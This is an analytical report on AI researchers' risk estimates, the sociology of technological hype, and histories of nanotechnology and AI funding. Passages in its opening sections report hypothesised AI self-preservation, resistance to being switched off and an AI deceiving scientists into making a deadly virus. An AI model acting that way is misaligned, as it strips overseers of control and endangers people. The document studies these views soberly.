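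The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off if they behaved badly, and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Each group's conclusion about the risk follows fairly naturally from its view of AI.

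But people do not divide neatly between these clusters of beliefs. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Their answers are consistent if they think that the danger is real but that campaigners exaggerate it.

Field's most quoted finding is that the least worried people knew the least about AI safety. Field asked respondents how well they knew terms such as "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off. The abstract says only 21 per cent had heard of this term, but the detailed results show that 21 per cent knew it at least fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight"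 well, meaning methods for supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That is possible, but people also choose what to read, and a researcher who finds the idea of an AI takeover silly is unlikely to study the literature on preventing one. Worried researchers may therefore know that literature better, but this doesn't show that they are right. The most worried respondents were also slightly less familiar with machine learning, so a sceptic could argue with as much justification that they are afraid because they don't know how the systems work.

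The link is also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. The sample included at most ten safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded Field's survey. Industry staff were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. There were at most 18 of them, but their answers are a reason to doubt that including more company researchers would have raised AI Impacts' risk figures.

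If ignorance caused the scepticism, teaching people the arguments should reduce it. Field tested this on a small scale by randomly giving respondents one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell about alignment and a news article that did not mention AGI. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. The reading took less than five minutes, so this was a weak test. Better evidence from AI Impacts fits Field's explanation badly, because respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe than those who had hardly thought about them.

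### Scientists who dismissed the danger, and two who stopped

After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared, several prominent researchers publicly rejected its argument. Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's deep-learning team and was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem might arise one day but saw nothing useful to do about it yet.

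Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought Bostrom's survey had asked the wrong people. In 2016 he asked the fellows of the AAAI, senior researchers whom the association has honoured, when they expected superintelligence to arrive, and published the results in MIT Technology Review. Of the 80 who answered, none expected it within ten years, 67.5 per cent thought it would take more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said it would never arrive. Etzioni concluded that the experts did not consider it a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine that he had asked only about dates. Someone who expects a dangerous technology in thirty years may well want to start preparing now.

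Yann LeCun has continued to dismiss the danger. TVW quoted him in November 2026 as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will stand between people and all the information they receive. He has long argued that language models lack the understanding of the physical world that general intelligence needs, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. The first argument is about how soon dangerous systems might arrive, and progress in language models has made it harder to defend. The second, which does not depend on timing, answers the fear of a power-hungry machine, but it is weaker against the argument that a system could resist being switched off merely because it had a task to finish.

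Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed their minds mainly about how soon AI might match or surpass human intelligence. Hinton told the New York Times in 2023 that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more, but no longer thought so. He had come to think that digital systems might be a better form of intelligence than brains, because thousands of copies of a model can learn different things and share them instantly, while people have to explain things to each other. Bengio had expected human-level AI to take decades or even centuries, but ChatGPT convinced him that it might take only years. He later wrote about how hard it was to accept that his life's work might do great harm, and suggested that other researchers had the same reason to avoid thinking about the danger.

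Hinton's and Bengio's conversions are good evidence that recent progress surprised people who understood the technology very well, but weaker evidence about what a superhuman machine would do, since neither man had seen one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) figures of 20 per cent for Bengio, 10 to 20 per cent for Hinton and less than 0.01 per cent for LeCun. Hinton has since told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everybody, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable.

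Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She objects to the form of the warnings, and told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". Her objection applies strongly to the claim that AI will kill everyone eventually, since nothing that happens beforehand could prove it wrong, but less to forecasts with dates and to steps in the argument that people can test.

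Researchers disagree about whether an AI system could wipe out humanity with an engineered virus. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, so a more strategic system could trick one of them into making something deadly. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, thinks this underestimates laboratory work, because the sequence, the temperature and the order of assembly all have to be right. If that were simple, he argues, designing drugs would be easy. Measuring how much a model helps people in a real laboratory could provide some evidence, although success there would still be a long way from killing everyone.

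Outsiders cannot always check the evidence for the warnings. In a November 2026 report, the testing organisation METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) called the report the most influential new evidence for an intelligence explosion, and noted that Anthropic had removed the most important data as commercially sensitive. A sceptic complained that the report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee who fears an intelligence explosion, also wanted far more concrete evidence.

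### What researchers think of the communities

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, did fieldwork among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University for his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Hans Moravec, who worked there, had written popular books predicting that people would move their minds into machines and live forever. Geraci compared Moravec's and Ray Kurzweil's books with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world, which also promises escape from a flawed world into a perfect one, in new and better bodies. Few of the roboticists he met consciously shared this vision, but he argued that they benefited from it because such books brought their field money and prestige.

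Geraci's fieldwork is better evidence of how far Moravec's views were from his colleagues' than of how those views affected funding. A researcher who spends time in a laboratory can learn what its members believe, but not why an agency approved a grant. Geraci was also writing mainly about promises of paradise. Predictions that robots will make us immortal and predictions that they will kill us both make robotics sound important, but only the promise of immortality is an obvious reason to fund more of it.

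Academics and futurists were still far apart several years later. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic recalls an event less than a decade ago, attended by both groups, where a young woman opened a conversation with "So when do you think the intelligence explosion will happen?" The academic was taken aback. AI researchers had gained a bad reputation when earlier promises failed, and had learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. The academic, who is now writing about self-improving machines, thinks university researchers remain a bit more cautious but that today's systems leave less to speculate about.

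AI ethics researchers tend to be more hostile. Lovely writes in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article, that they often dismiss AGI as science fiction, or even as a fraud that distracts from present harm. Most of them support regulating AI, so they sometimes want the same laws as the people giving the warnings, though for different reasons.

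A researcher can also accept the warning without having any connection to the people best known for giving it. Even if worried researchers were twice as likely as others to reply, about a third of the people AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 would put the risk at 10 per cent or more. That is over 6,000 people, while AI safety organisations had about 1,100 staff a year later, so most of the worried researchers must work on something else. It makes little sense to dismiss their opinion because of what one thinks of effective altruists, or to count them as supporters of everything effective altruists propose.

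*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) takes up I. J. Good's idea and has an equally mixed group of authors. They include Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it). Others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and one is Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher known for defending longtermism. Their collaboration shows that the question has become respectable, but not that they share a p(doom) or a philosophy.

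People who seek out discussions of AI risk give much higher estimates than researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer in the 40 to 60 per cent range to a question adapted from AI Impacts, before anyone had spoken. The non-profit Palisade Research has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whom it found through its own contacts. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about half and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind at 10 per cent or more. Palisade says its sample is not representative and contains too many people from safety teams. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers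 to be suspicious of her too, because an AI laboratory pays her salary.

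## How do expectations steer money and research in new technologies?

A forecast about AI can change what happens even if it is wrong. Because of it, an investor may back a company, a student may change her degree, or a government may start a research programme to avoid falling behind. Since the 1990s, a group of sociologists has studied how people act on such expectations. Their work differs from surveys of AI researchers, which record what people expect.

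*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this approach as looking at the future instead of looking into it. Brown and Michael study how people use claims about a technology's future to raise money, coordinate their work and manage uncertainty, rather than trying to predict whether the technology will work. The Expectations Network has connected researchers who study this since 2002. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) describes expectations as "wishful enactments of a desired future". It uses the word "enactments" because people who talk about a future as if it were on its way often start organising for it.

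### How a promise becomes an obligation

The field's best-known idea, that people convert promises into requirements, comes from *Promising technology*, a Dutch doctoral thesis (Van Lente, 1993). Van Lente studied a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology (filters that separate substances) and the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. At Akzo, expectations about the project shaped its research agenda and protected it inside the company.

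The history of high-definition television illustrates these steps. The promise was a much sharper picture, which Japan's public broadcaster had been working on since the 1960s. It got worldwide attention in 1986, when Japan proposed its system as a global standard and European governments feared for their own electronics industry. They responded with protected funding, which is money for work that nobody yet expects to make a profit, and set up a joint programme to build a rival system called HD-MAC. The engineers set an agenda by turning "a sharper picture" into specifications such as 1,250 lines on the screen. These became obligations because governments had paid for them and manufacturers had planned around them. The programme broadcast the 1992 Olympics in HD-MAC, but by then American engineers had shown that digital television was better, and Europe abandoned its system in 1993.

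The European programme failed, but most households in rich countries eventually bought a high-definition television. A general promise can often survive the failure of a particular project. In 1998 Van Lente and Arie Rip described a promise as a structure that does not exist yet, which people begin to fill with projects and jobs. Someone who doubts the promise may still have to join in, because staying out is risky if everyone else turns out to be right.

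The steps usually repeat. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, explain that each round can narrow the gap between the promise and what researchers are doing, but does not always. Sometimes expectations collapse and people stop acting on them, and then expectations grow again in the same field, perhaps in a different form. AI research has been through this pattern in at least two "AI winters", when funding fell after promises were not met.

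*On the economics of techno-scientific promises* (Joly, 2010) argues that a promise gets this far only if people find it legitimate and credible. It gains legitimacy by offering to solve a problem people already consider serious, and more so if the problem looks urgent. European officials, for example, often warn that Europe will lose a technological race and then be unable to afford its welfare states. A promise's credibility depends on the record and connections of whoever makes it, and on support from specialists. Joly adds that promoters also have to make the alternatives look unpromising. In the 1980s, molecular biologists who wanted support for genetically modified crops described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with little left to offer.

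### Forecasts that change the outcome

Sociologists call a statement about the future performative if it helps cause or prevent what it describes. Joly gives an example that the sociologist Robert Merton used in 1948. If enough depositors hear that a bank is about to collapse, they withdraw their money and the bank collapses. Similarly, a technology can become better partly because many people adopt it early, which attracts suppliers, trained users and further improvements.

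The best-known case in computing is Moore's law. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. Chip companies eventually wrote the doubling into shared plans, and each supplier worked to that schedule because it expected the others to do the same. Joly thinks calling such a pattern a "law" makes the future look inescapable, although the pattern continues only if companies keep paying for it.

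In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then working with OpenAI, published "scaling laws" showing that language models improve predictably as they grow and train on more data with more computing power. This gave companies a reason to buy more chips, which they used to build the larger models the paper had described. But buying chips could not have improved the models if the paper had been wrong. A rumour can destroy a bank because banks depend on confidence, but a new technology needs more than confidence because it also has to work. Brown and Michael similarly write that a promised future can meet resistance from the materials, as well as from professionals and the public.

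Forecasts can also lead people to prevent what was predicted. Programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and little went wrong. Many people then concluded that the warnings had been hype. They had some evidence, since countries that had done much less also had few serious failures, but the low number of failures alone could not show whether the warnings had been justified. If people take precautions against an AI catastrophe and none occurs, it will be similarly difficult to judge the warnings.

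A promise may also stop people from pursuing alternatives. Joly argues that agricultural researchers who concentrated on genetically modified crops neglected ecological farming methods, which might have brought large benefits. Once an option has gone without support for long enough, nobody can say how well it would have done.

It is much harder to measure how much money expectations move. Van Lente's cases show people using promises to defend projects, but not what would have happened if they had promised less. *The role of expectation in innovation evolution* (Shi and Herniman, 2023) describes a more systematic study, in which Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public expressions of expectation about Dutch biofuels from 2000 to 2008. They found signs of rising and falling hype for all three technologies they examined. But oil prices and European energy policy also changed in those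 years and could have affected both the optimism and the investment. Researchers have shown convincingly that expectations help direct money, but not how large the effect is.

### Those who promote and those who choose

Researchers call the people who develop a technology "enactors" and those who decide whether to support it "selectors". The two groups have different interests. In *Competing expectations*, a thesis about the hydrogen car, Bakker (2011) writes that selectors such as governments and companies can support only a few new technologies. Because a technology at an early stage is nowhere near its best, they have to compare promises rather than just current prices and performance.

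The American government's support for hydrogen cars shows how quickly such comparisons can change. In January 2003 President George W. Bush proposed $1.2 billion for hydrogen research, and hoped that a child born that day could have a hydrogen car as a first car. In 2009 his successor's energy department tried to cut the money for hydrogen cars and favoured batteries, partly because batteries had begun to look better. In 2019, when that child turned sixteen, the United States had fewer than 10,000 hydrogen cars.

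In AI, companies are enactors, while investors and governments are supposed to be selectors. But investors have a selector's interests only until they invest. After that, they gain if other people believe the promise too, so a venture capitalist who praises AGI on a podcast may be acting as a promoter.

Brown and Michael argue that people's expectations of a technology also depend on how closely they are involved in producing the knowledge behind it. They draw on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who found that the people who make a technology often see more uncertainty in it than the managers and users who rely on their reports. AI may be an exception. In the 2025 interviews about automating AI research, staff at the leading laboratories were less sceptical about explosive growth than academics were. The laboratory staff may know more about the newest systems, but they also have more to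 gain from believing in them.

People also use the past to argue about the future. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, through interviews with specialists, discussions with members of the public and documents going back more than twenty years. They distinguish what people remember a field promising from how people use those memories to argue about what to do next. The memories are often unreliable because people tend to revise them to fit what happened, a problem that written, dated forecasts protect against.

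A technology's past disappointments do not reliably predict its future either. Xenotransplantation looked like a failed promise when Brown and Michael were writing, but since 2022 surgeons have transplanted gene-edited pig hearts and kidneys into living patients.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The most familiar picture of rising and falling expectations is the "hype cycle", first drawn in 1995 by Jackie Fenn of Gartner, an American technology consultancy. It plots expectations against time. An "innovation trigger" raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", after which they fall into a "trough of disillusionment". Expectations then rise more gently along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity", where people use the technology routinely.

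Fenn's chart joins two curves: a peak on the left for excitement, and a rise on the right for the technology's actual improvement. She used it to warn Gartner's clients not to buy a technology just because everyone was talking about it, or to dismiss it as soon as the excitement faded. The advice is sensible, and the chart became popular partly because people understood it at a glance.

The hype cycle has serious problems as a theory. Shi and Herniman point out that its users disagree on whether the vertical axis measures expectations or visibility. These can differ, since newspapers may write about a technology constantly because it is failing. Investors, engineers and customers can also have different expectations at the same time. Most importantly, the shape implies that a technology which survives its trough will succeed, but many technologies never recover. The curve does not help a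 buyer tell whether a product in the trough is like the internet in 2002 or is simply a bad product.

Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, tested whether hype follows a standard pattern by comparing internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity. They concluded that hype patterns vary a lot, and that a field's ability to cope with disappointment depends on how expectations at different levels affect one another.

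The later histories of the three technologies support their doubts about a single curve. Companies began selling software for internet phone calls in 1995, and after Skype appeared in 2003 such calls became so ordinary that people stopped noticing them. Gene therapy had a much longer setback. Doctors began the first approved trial in 1990, but a teenage volunteer died in another trial in 1999. European regulators did not approve a treatment until 2012, and American regulators did not until 2017.

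High-temperature superconductors caused a sensation among physicists in 1986 and 1987. These ceramics carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than earlier superconductors. People predicted power lines that would waste no energy, but the ceramics were brittle and hard to make into wire. They still have mostly specialised uses, such as powerful magnets.

Gene therapy also shows how the levels of expectation interact. The hope of curing inherited diseases kept researchers going after particular trials failed. But Joly notes that the failures also led scholars and the American drug regulator to question the promise of biotechnology as a whole.

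### The people who rank promises

Gartner's analysts help manage hype, according to Pollock and Williams, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh. Their book *After Hype* (2026) proposes a new field, "hype studies", to examine how people produce and manage hype instead of only condemning it. They call the dot-com boom of the 1990s "hype in the wild", because entrepreneurs and journalists could inflate expectations without answering for them. After the crash, they argue, firms such as Gartner partly tamed hype by sorting and ranking promises for business customers.

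Ranking technologies on the hype cycle involves a lot of judgement. Dozens of analysts may argue over one version, and each has to defend a technology's position with evidence from suppliers and customers. They worry about becoming too fond of the technologies they cover and moving them along the curve too soon. One analyst also admitted that his colleagues had failed to see how important the smartphone would be.

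Pollock and Williams's main example is Juvo, a financial technology company founded in 2014. Juvo used records of prepaid phone top-ups to create financial identities that could help people without a credit history to borrow. Analysts ignored the company at first because it did not fit any of their categories. Juvo then hired specialists in dealing with analysts and renamed its product "financial identity as a service". Analysts endorsed the new category, and Juvo secured a partnership with Mastercard.

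Pollock and Williams conclude that firms do better if they know how to present a promise in the analysts' terms, which favors North American companies with the right contacts. One success cannot show how often this works, and Mastercard may have liked the product for other reasons. But the example shows a promise gaining acceptance because its owners changed the description and not the technology.

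They see the same process in generative AI. In 2024, within months of the most extravagant claims, analyst firms divided the field into areas such as autonomous coding and AI safety tools, and gave each its own adoption curve. Buyers could then judge whether coding tools were ready without deciding whether AI would transform civilisation.

Analysts have much less influence over the companies that build the largest models. Gartner placed generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023 and in the trough of disillusionment in 2025. The following year, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still planned to invest more than $700 billion. Many ordinary businesses were disappointed with their first AI projects while the largest technology companies were becoming more confident, so a single curve could not describe both groups.

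### Nanotechnology with and without Drexler

Nanotechnology, the engineering of structures a few billionths of a metre across, is the case most like AI. Its best-known visionary, the American engineer Eric Drexler, belonged to the same intellectual world as the early transhumanists. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), which has a foreword by Marvin Minsky, he imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules in precise positions. They would make goods very cheaply and repair the human body from inside. Drexler also warned that machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world, a danger that became known as "grey goo".

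Drexler made nanotechnology famous. He founded the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson in 1986 to prepare for it, and in 1992 he explained it at a Senate hearing led by Al Gore. Scientists also had their own reasons to be excited. New microscopes let them see and move single atoms, and in 1989 researchers at IBM spelled the company's name with 35 of them. So while historians can credit Drexler with much of the public attention, it is harder to say how much of the later funding he was responsible for.

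On 21 January 2000, President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative. He spoke of materials ten times as strong as steel and of finding tumours when they were only a few cells across, and said some of the goals might take twenty years or more. He credited the physicist Richard Feynman, who in 1959 had talked about arranging atoms, and did not mention Drexler. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from about $270 million in 2000 to $464 million in 2001, $1.2 billion in 2005 and $1.9 billion in 2010.

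Borup and Konrad (2004) call nanotechnology an umbrella term that brought together existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. A chemist who had studied small particles for years could now get a nanotechnology grant, which helped the government build a large field quickly. It also meant that most people in the new field had no interest in building assemblers.

By then, Drexler's fears had become a problem for them. In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an essay in *Wired* that listed self-copying nanomachines among the technologies that might end humanity. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist who had campaigned for the federal programme, set out to show that assemblers were impossible. He argued in 2001 that a chemical reaction involves several atoms at once, so an assembler would need a "finger" to control each of them. Because the fingers would also be made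 of atoms, he said, they would be too fat to fit into the space and would stick to whatever they held.

Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already build complicated molecules with tiny machinery. In a December 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that this machinery works in water and cannot make things like steel or silicon chips. Drexler said his machines would use a different chemistry, without water, which he had described in a technical book. Smalley was not persuaded, and accused Drexler and his supporters of frightening children.

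That same week President Bush signed a law authorising $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. An earlier version had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's programme, but Congress changed this to the less controversial "molecular self-assembly". In its 2006 review, the National Research Council said that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems could achieve, and recommended funding work that could lead to experimental demonstrations. Nobody had shown that Drexler was wrong, but he had lost the argument over how to spend the money, and his assemblers became the kind of neglected option that Joly describes.

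Officials still repeated many of Drexler's promises. Joly quotes an American undersecretary of commerce who said in December 2004 that trying to halt nanotechnology would be "unethical", because it might feed the hungry, repair the environment, restore sight to the blind and lengthen human life. Some of these hopes had been in Drexler's book, but the officials left out the machine that was supposed to fulfil them and the danger that came with it.

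A vague promise can also come true because of how its terms are defined. In 2001 a report for the National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would affect $1 trillion worth of products a year within 10 to 15 years. Lux Research, a consultancy, later found that sales of "nano-enabled" products had passed that figure in 2013. But such totals count the full price of a product even if only a small part of it involves nanotechnology.

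The history of AI is similar in several ways. Small groups of enthusiasts developed an ambitious idea of a technology that could bring both abundance and catastrophe, and a much larger field later adopted their vocabulary. Many companies now call their software "AI" much as chemists once called their work "nano". Scientists who want support for ordinary research have a reason to distance themselves from people who talk about the end of the world.

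The nanotechnology mainstream pushed out Eric Drexler and his goal of building molecular assemblers, which prominent chemists said could not work. In AI, by contrast, people who took AGI seriously founded or joined the leading companies and made it their official aim. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also came to think that superhuman AI might arrive soon.

AI is also funded differently from nanotechnology. American nanotechnology depended heavily on a federal programme that spent roughly $45 billion in 25 years, while four companies planned to spend about sixteen times that amount in 2026 alone. A legislator could remove Drexler's programme by changing a few words in a bill, but nobody has that kind of control over private investment in AI. AI companies also sell general-purpose systems that millions of people can try, whereas Drexler never had an assembler to show anyone.

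### Deep hype

In the most ambitious recent theory of AGI hype, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that ordinary hype is short-lived because people soon see whether a product works, whereas "deep hype" can last for decades because no single disappointment refutes it. He compares AGI with nuclear fusion and quantum computing, which also always seem just out of reach.

He identifies nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain the promise of AGI. Four concern what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The other five concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each lets people imagine what they like, so an investor thinking of profits, a general thinking of military advantage and a doctor thinking of new cures can all support the same project.

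Belsunces Gonçalves thinks "sociotechnical fictions" fill these gaps. These are imagined things that people take seriously because they appear in technical papers, company documents or testimony to politicians rather than in novels. Venture capitalists benefit from these fictions because they make their money from a few investments that grow enormously, so they may prefer a small chance of transforming the whole economy to a good chance of a modest profit. He cites the funding round announced in spring 2025, in which OpenAI was to raise up to $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, although nobody agreed on what AGI was.

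His evidence is strongest on dates and definitions. In September 2024 Sam Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 or 2040. A month later Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, a forecast that no date could prove wrong. OpenAI and Microsoft had also reportedly agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Under that definition, a system that sold advertisements very well could count as AGI while a far more capable one did not because its owner charged too little.

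The causal claims are weaker. Belsunces Gonçalves says that changes in AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition, but he does not compare the dates of the forecasts with the dates of the investments. He also places the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development six days after Altman's Senate testimony of May 2023, although the letter came out that March. OpenAI also already had hundreds of millions of users and fast-growing sales, so its investors were not relying only on distant promises.

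Short-term promises have been easier to check, and AI companies have met many of them. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would guess the next piece of unseen computer code, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. In January 2025 Altman said that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year, and by the end of the year many software companies were using agents to write code. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI "almost entirely speculative", but as general-purpose models do more kinds of work, they provide more evidence about whether a system could do nearly all kinds.

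He anticipates part of this objection by saying that AGI gains credibility from the visible progress of generative AI. Investors do make that inference, and it isn't always a mistake. If a company keeps its promises about writing software, investors have good reason to believe its next promise about software, and some reason to believe that its systems will learn other office work. But this is very little evidence that AI will let people colonise the galaxy, which Demis Hassabis has suggested could follow from AGI. Deep hype therefore describes the grandest promises well but the field as a whole poorly.

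Even a promise about AGI can be checked if the people making it agree on what would count as AGI and who decides. Shane Legg estimated in 2011 that there was an even chance of AGI by 2028. A single 50 per cent forecast cannot be proved wrong, but once the date has passed, readers can score it alongside others if they have agreed on a definition. OpenAI and Microsoft had a financial reason to settle how AGI would be judged, because their rights under their contract would change once it was reached. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built it.

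## Do AI researchers overpromise to win funding?

AI researchers sometimes exaggerate in grant proposals, and several have admitted it, saying that funders expect it. It is harder to show that exaggeration wins money. The common claim that broken promises then cause an "AI winter" is only partly true.

### The first promises

Even the name "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application. In 1955 the mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, where they hoped ten people could make a significant advance in two months. Galanos quotes McCarthy telling a television audience in 1973 that he invented the term while "trying to get money for a summer study", which got a laugh. But McCarthy also wanted a name that stated his goal openly. He had previously helped to collect papers under the blander title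 "automata studies", and was disappointed when most of them were about automata and not about human-level intelligence.

The forecasts soon became bolder. In 1960 Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, wrote that machines would be able to do any job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". He was wrong by decades. *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a historical column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, points out that people working on computer graphics and databases were also too optimistic, but that their fields eventually delivered what they had promised. AI has since come much closer to what Simon described, mostly by other methods.

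The American military's research agency, ARPA, reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. ARPA chose groups it knew, without competitive review, and did not ask for specific results, so researchers didn't have to promise a particular machine by a particular date. But they had expensive computers to pay for and nothing to sell, so they depended on a few officials continuing to believe that a great success was near.

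Many researchers probably believed their own promises. A retired researcher who worked in Edinburgh as a visitor in the early 1970s told Galanos that the early predictions came from excitement, not dishonesty. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT, once thought one summer might be enough to solve the problems of computer vision. Researchers discovered how hard such problems were by trying to program solutions, after they had already put their forecasts in grant applications.

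Experts can make this kind of mistake too. Dandurand, Claveau and colleagues (2020), in *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, point out that specialists know a technology well but often know little about the places where people will use it.

### The Lighthill report and the winter that may not have happened

Popular histories usually describe two AI winters, the first from 1974 to 1980. Much of the blame for that first winter goes to James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973. Lighthill approved of practical work on automation and of using computers to study the brain, but he opposed funding the ambitious work that was supposed to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence.

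The council had commissioned Lighthill to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain, so it had apparently made its decision before he wrote anything. The retired researcher, who was in the audience when Lighthill debated McCarthy and Michie on television, thought people exaggerate the report's effect. He blamed rivalry more. Edinburgh had several competing AI groups, other scientists envied their funding, and anyone who wanted to criticise one kind of AI could easily find a supporter of another kind to help.

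Communications of the ACM argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. Its best evidence is the membership of the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. The group grew from 1,241 members when Lighthill's report appeared to 3,500 by mid-1978, during what should have been the worst years. ACM's total membership grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978.

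Membership measures interest better than it measures funding, since anyone can join a society without a grant. According to the column, the leading American laboratories may have suffered, but for a reason that had little to do with broken promises. During the Vietnam War, Congress worried that the military had too much influence over universities, and it barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. People from those laboratories later wrote the memoirs and gave the keynote speeches, which may be why their bad decade is remembered as a bad decade for the whole field.

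Machine translation is a clearer case of researchers losing money because their results disappointed. American agencies had funded the research generously during the Cold War. In 1966 a committee sponsored by the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation reported that progress was poor, and the funding largely stopped.

### Japan's challenge and the bust that followed

The second boom began when Japan launched its Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, led a campaign to persuade Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing, as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Feigenbaum also co-founded three companies, so he had a business as well as a scientific interest in raising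 the alarm.

Governments responded quickly. Britain set up the Alvey programme, the European Community set up ESPRIT, and DARPA (formerly ARPA) started the Strategic Computing Initiative.

| Programme | Approximate cost | What it promised | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan, 1982–1992) | ¥55 billion | Computers that reason and converse | Prototype parallel computers and software that few people adopted |
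| Alvey (Britain, 1983–1988) | £350 million, of which government paid £200 million | A more competitive British computer industry | Closer links between universities and companies, but few successful products |
| Strategic Computing (United States, 1983–1993) | $1 billion | Military systems that see, understand speech and drive themselves | Good progress on speech recognition, but no usable driverless vehicle |

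DARPA sold its programme to Congress by promising direct military applications. It assumed that existing methods would scale up once hardware improved, but they did not. At the end of 1987 it abandoned its main effort to build a driverless vehicle. However, it had also funded the Navlab project at Carnegie Mellon University, which contributed to later work on self-driving vehicles, though this benefit was not yet apparent in 1990.

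Private investors meanwhile funded expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the most famous one, XCON, which worked out how to assemble computers ordered from the manufacturer DEC. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and almost every textbook on the subject repeated the story.

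The systems worked but needed constant upkeep. By 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its rules and the software that ran them. Few other companies could afford that, and many found they had to hire new experts for a product meant to replace experts. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, also began with bold academic ideas and start-ups close to universities. They became standard business software and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies. Hype surrounded both technologies, so it cannot explain why only one industry collapsed.

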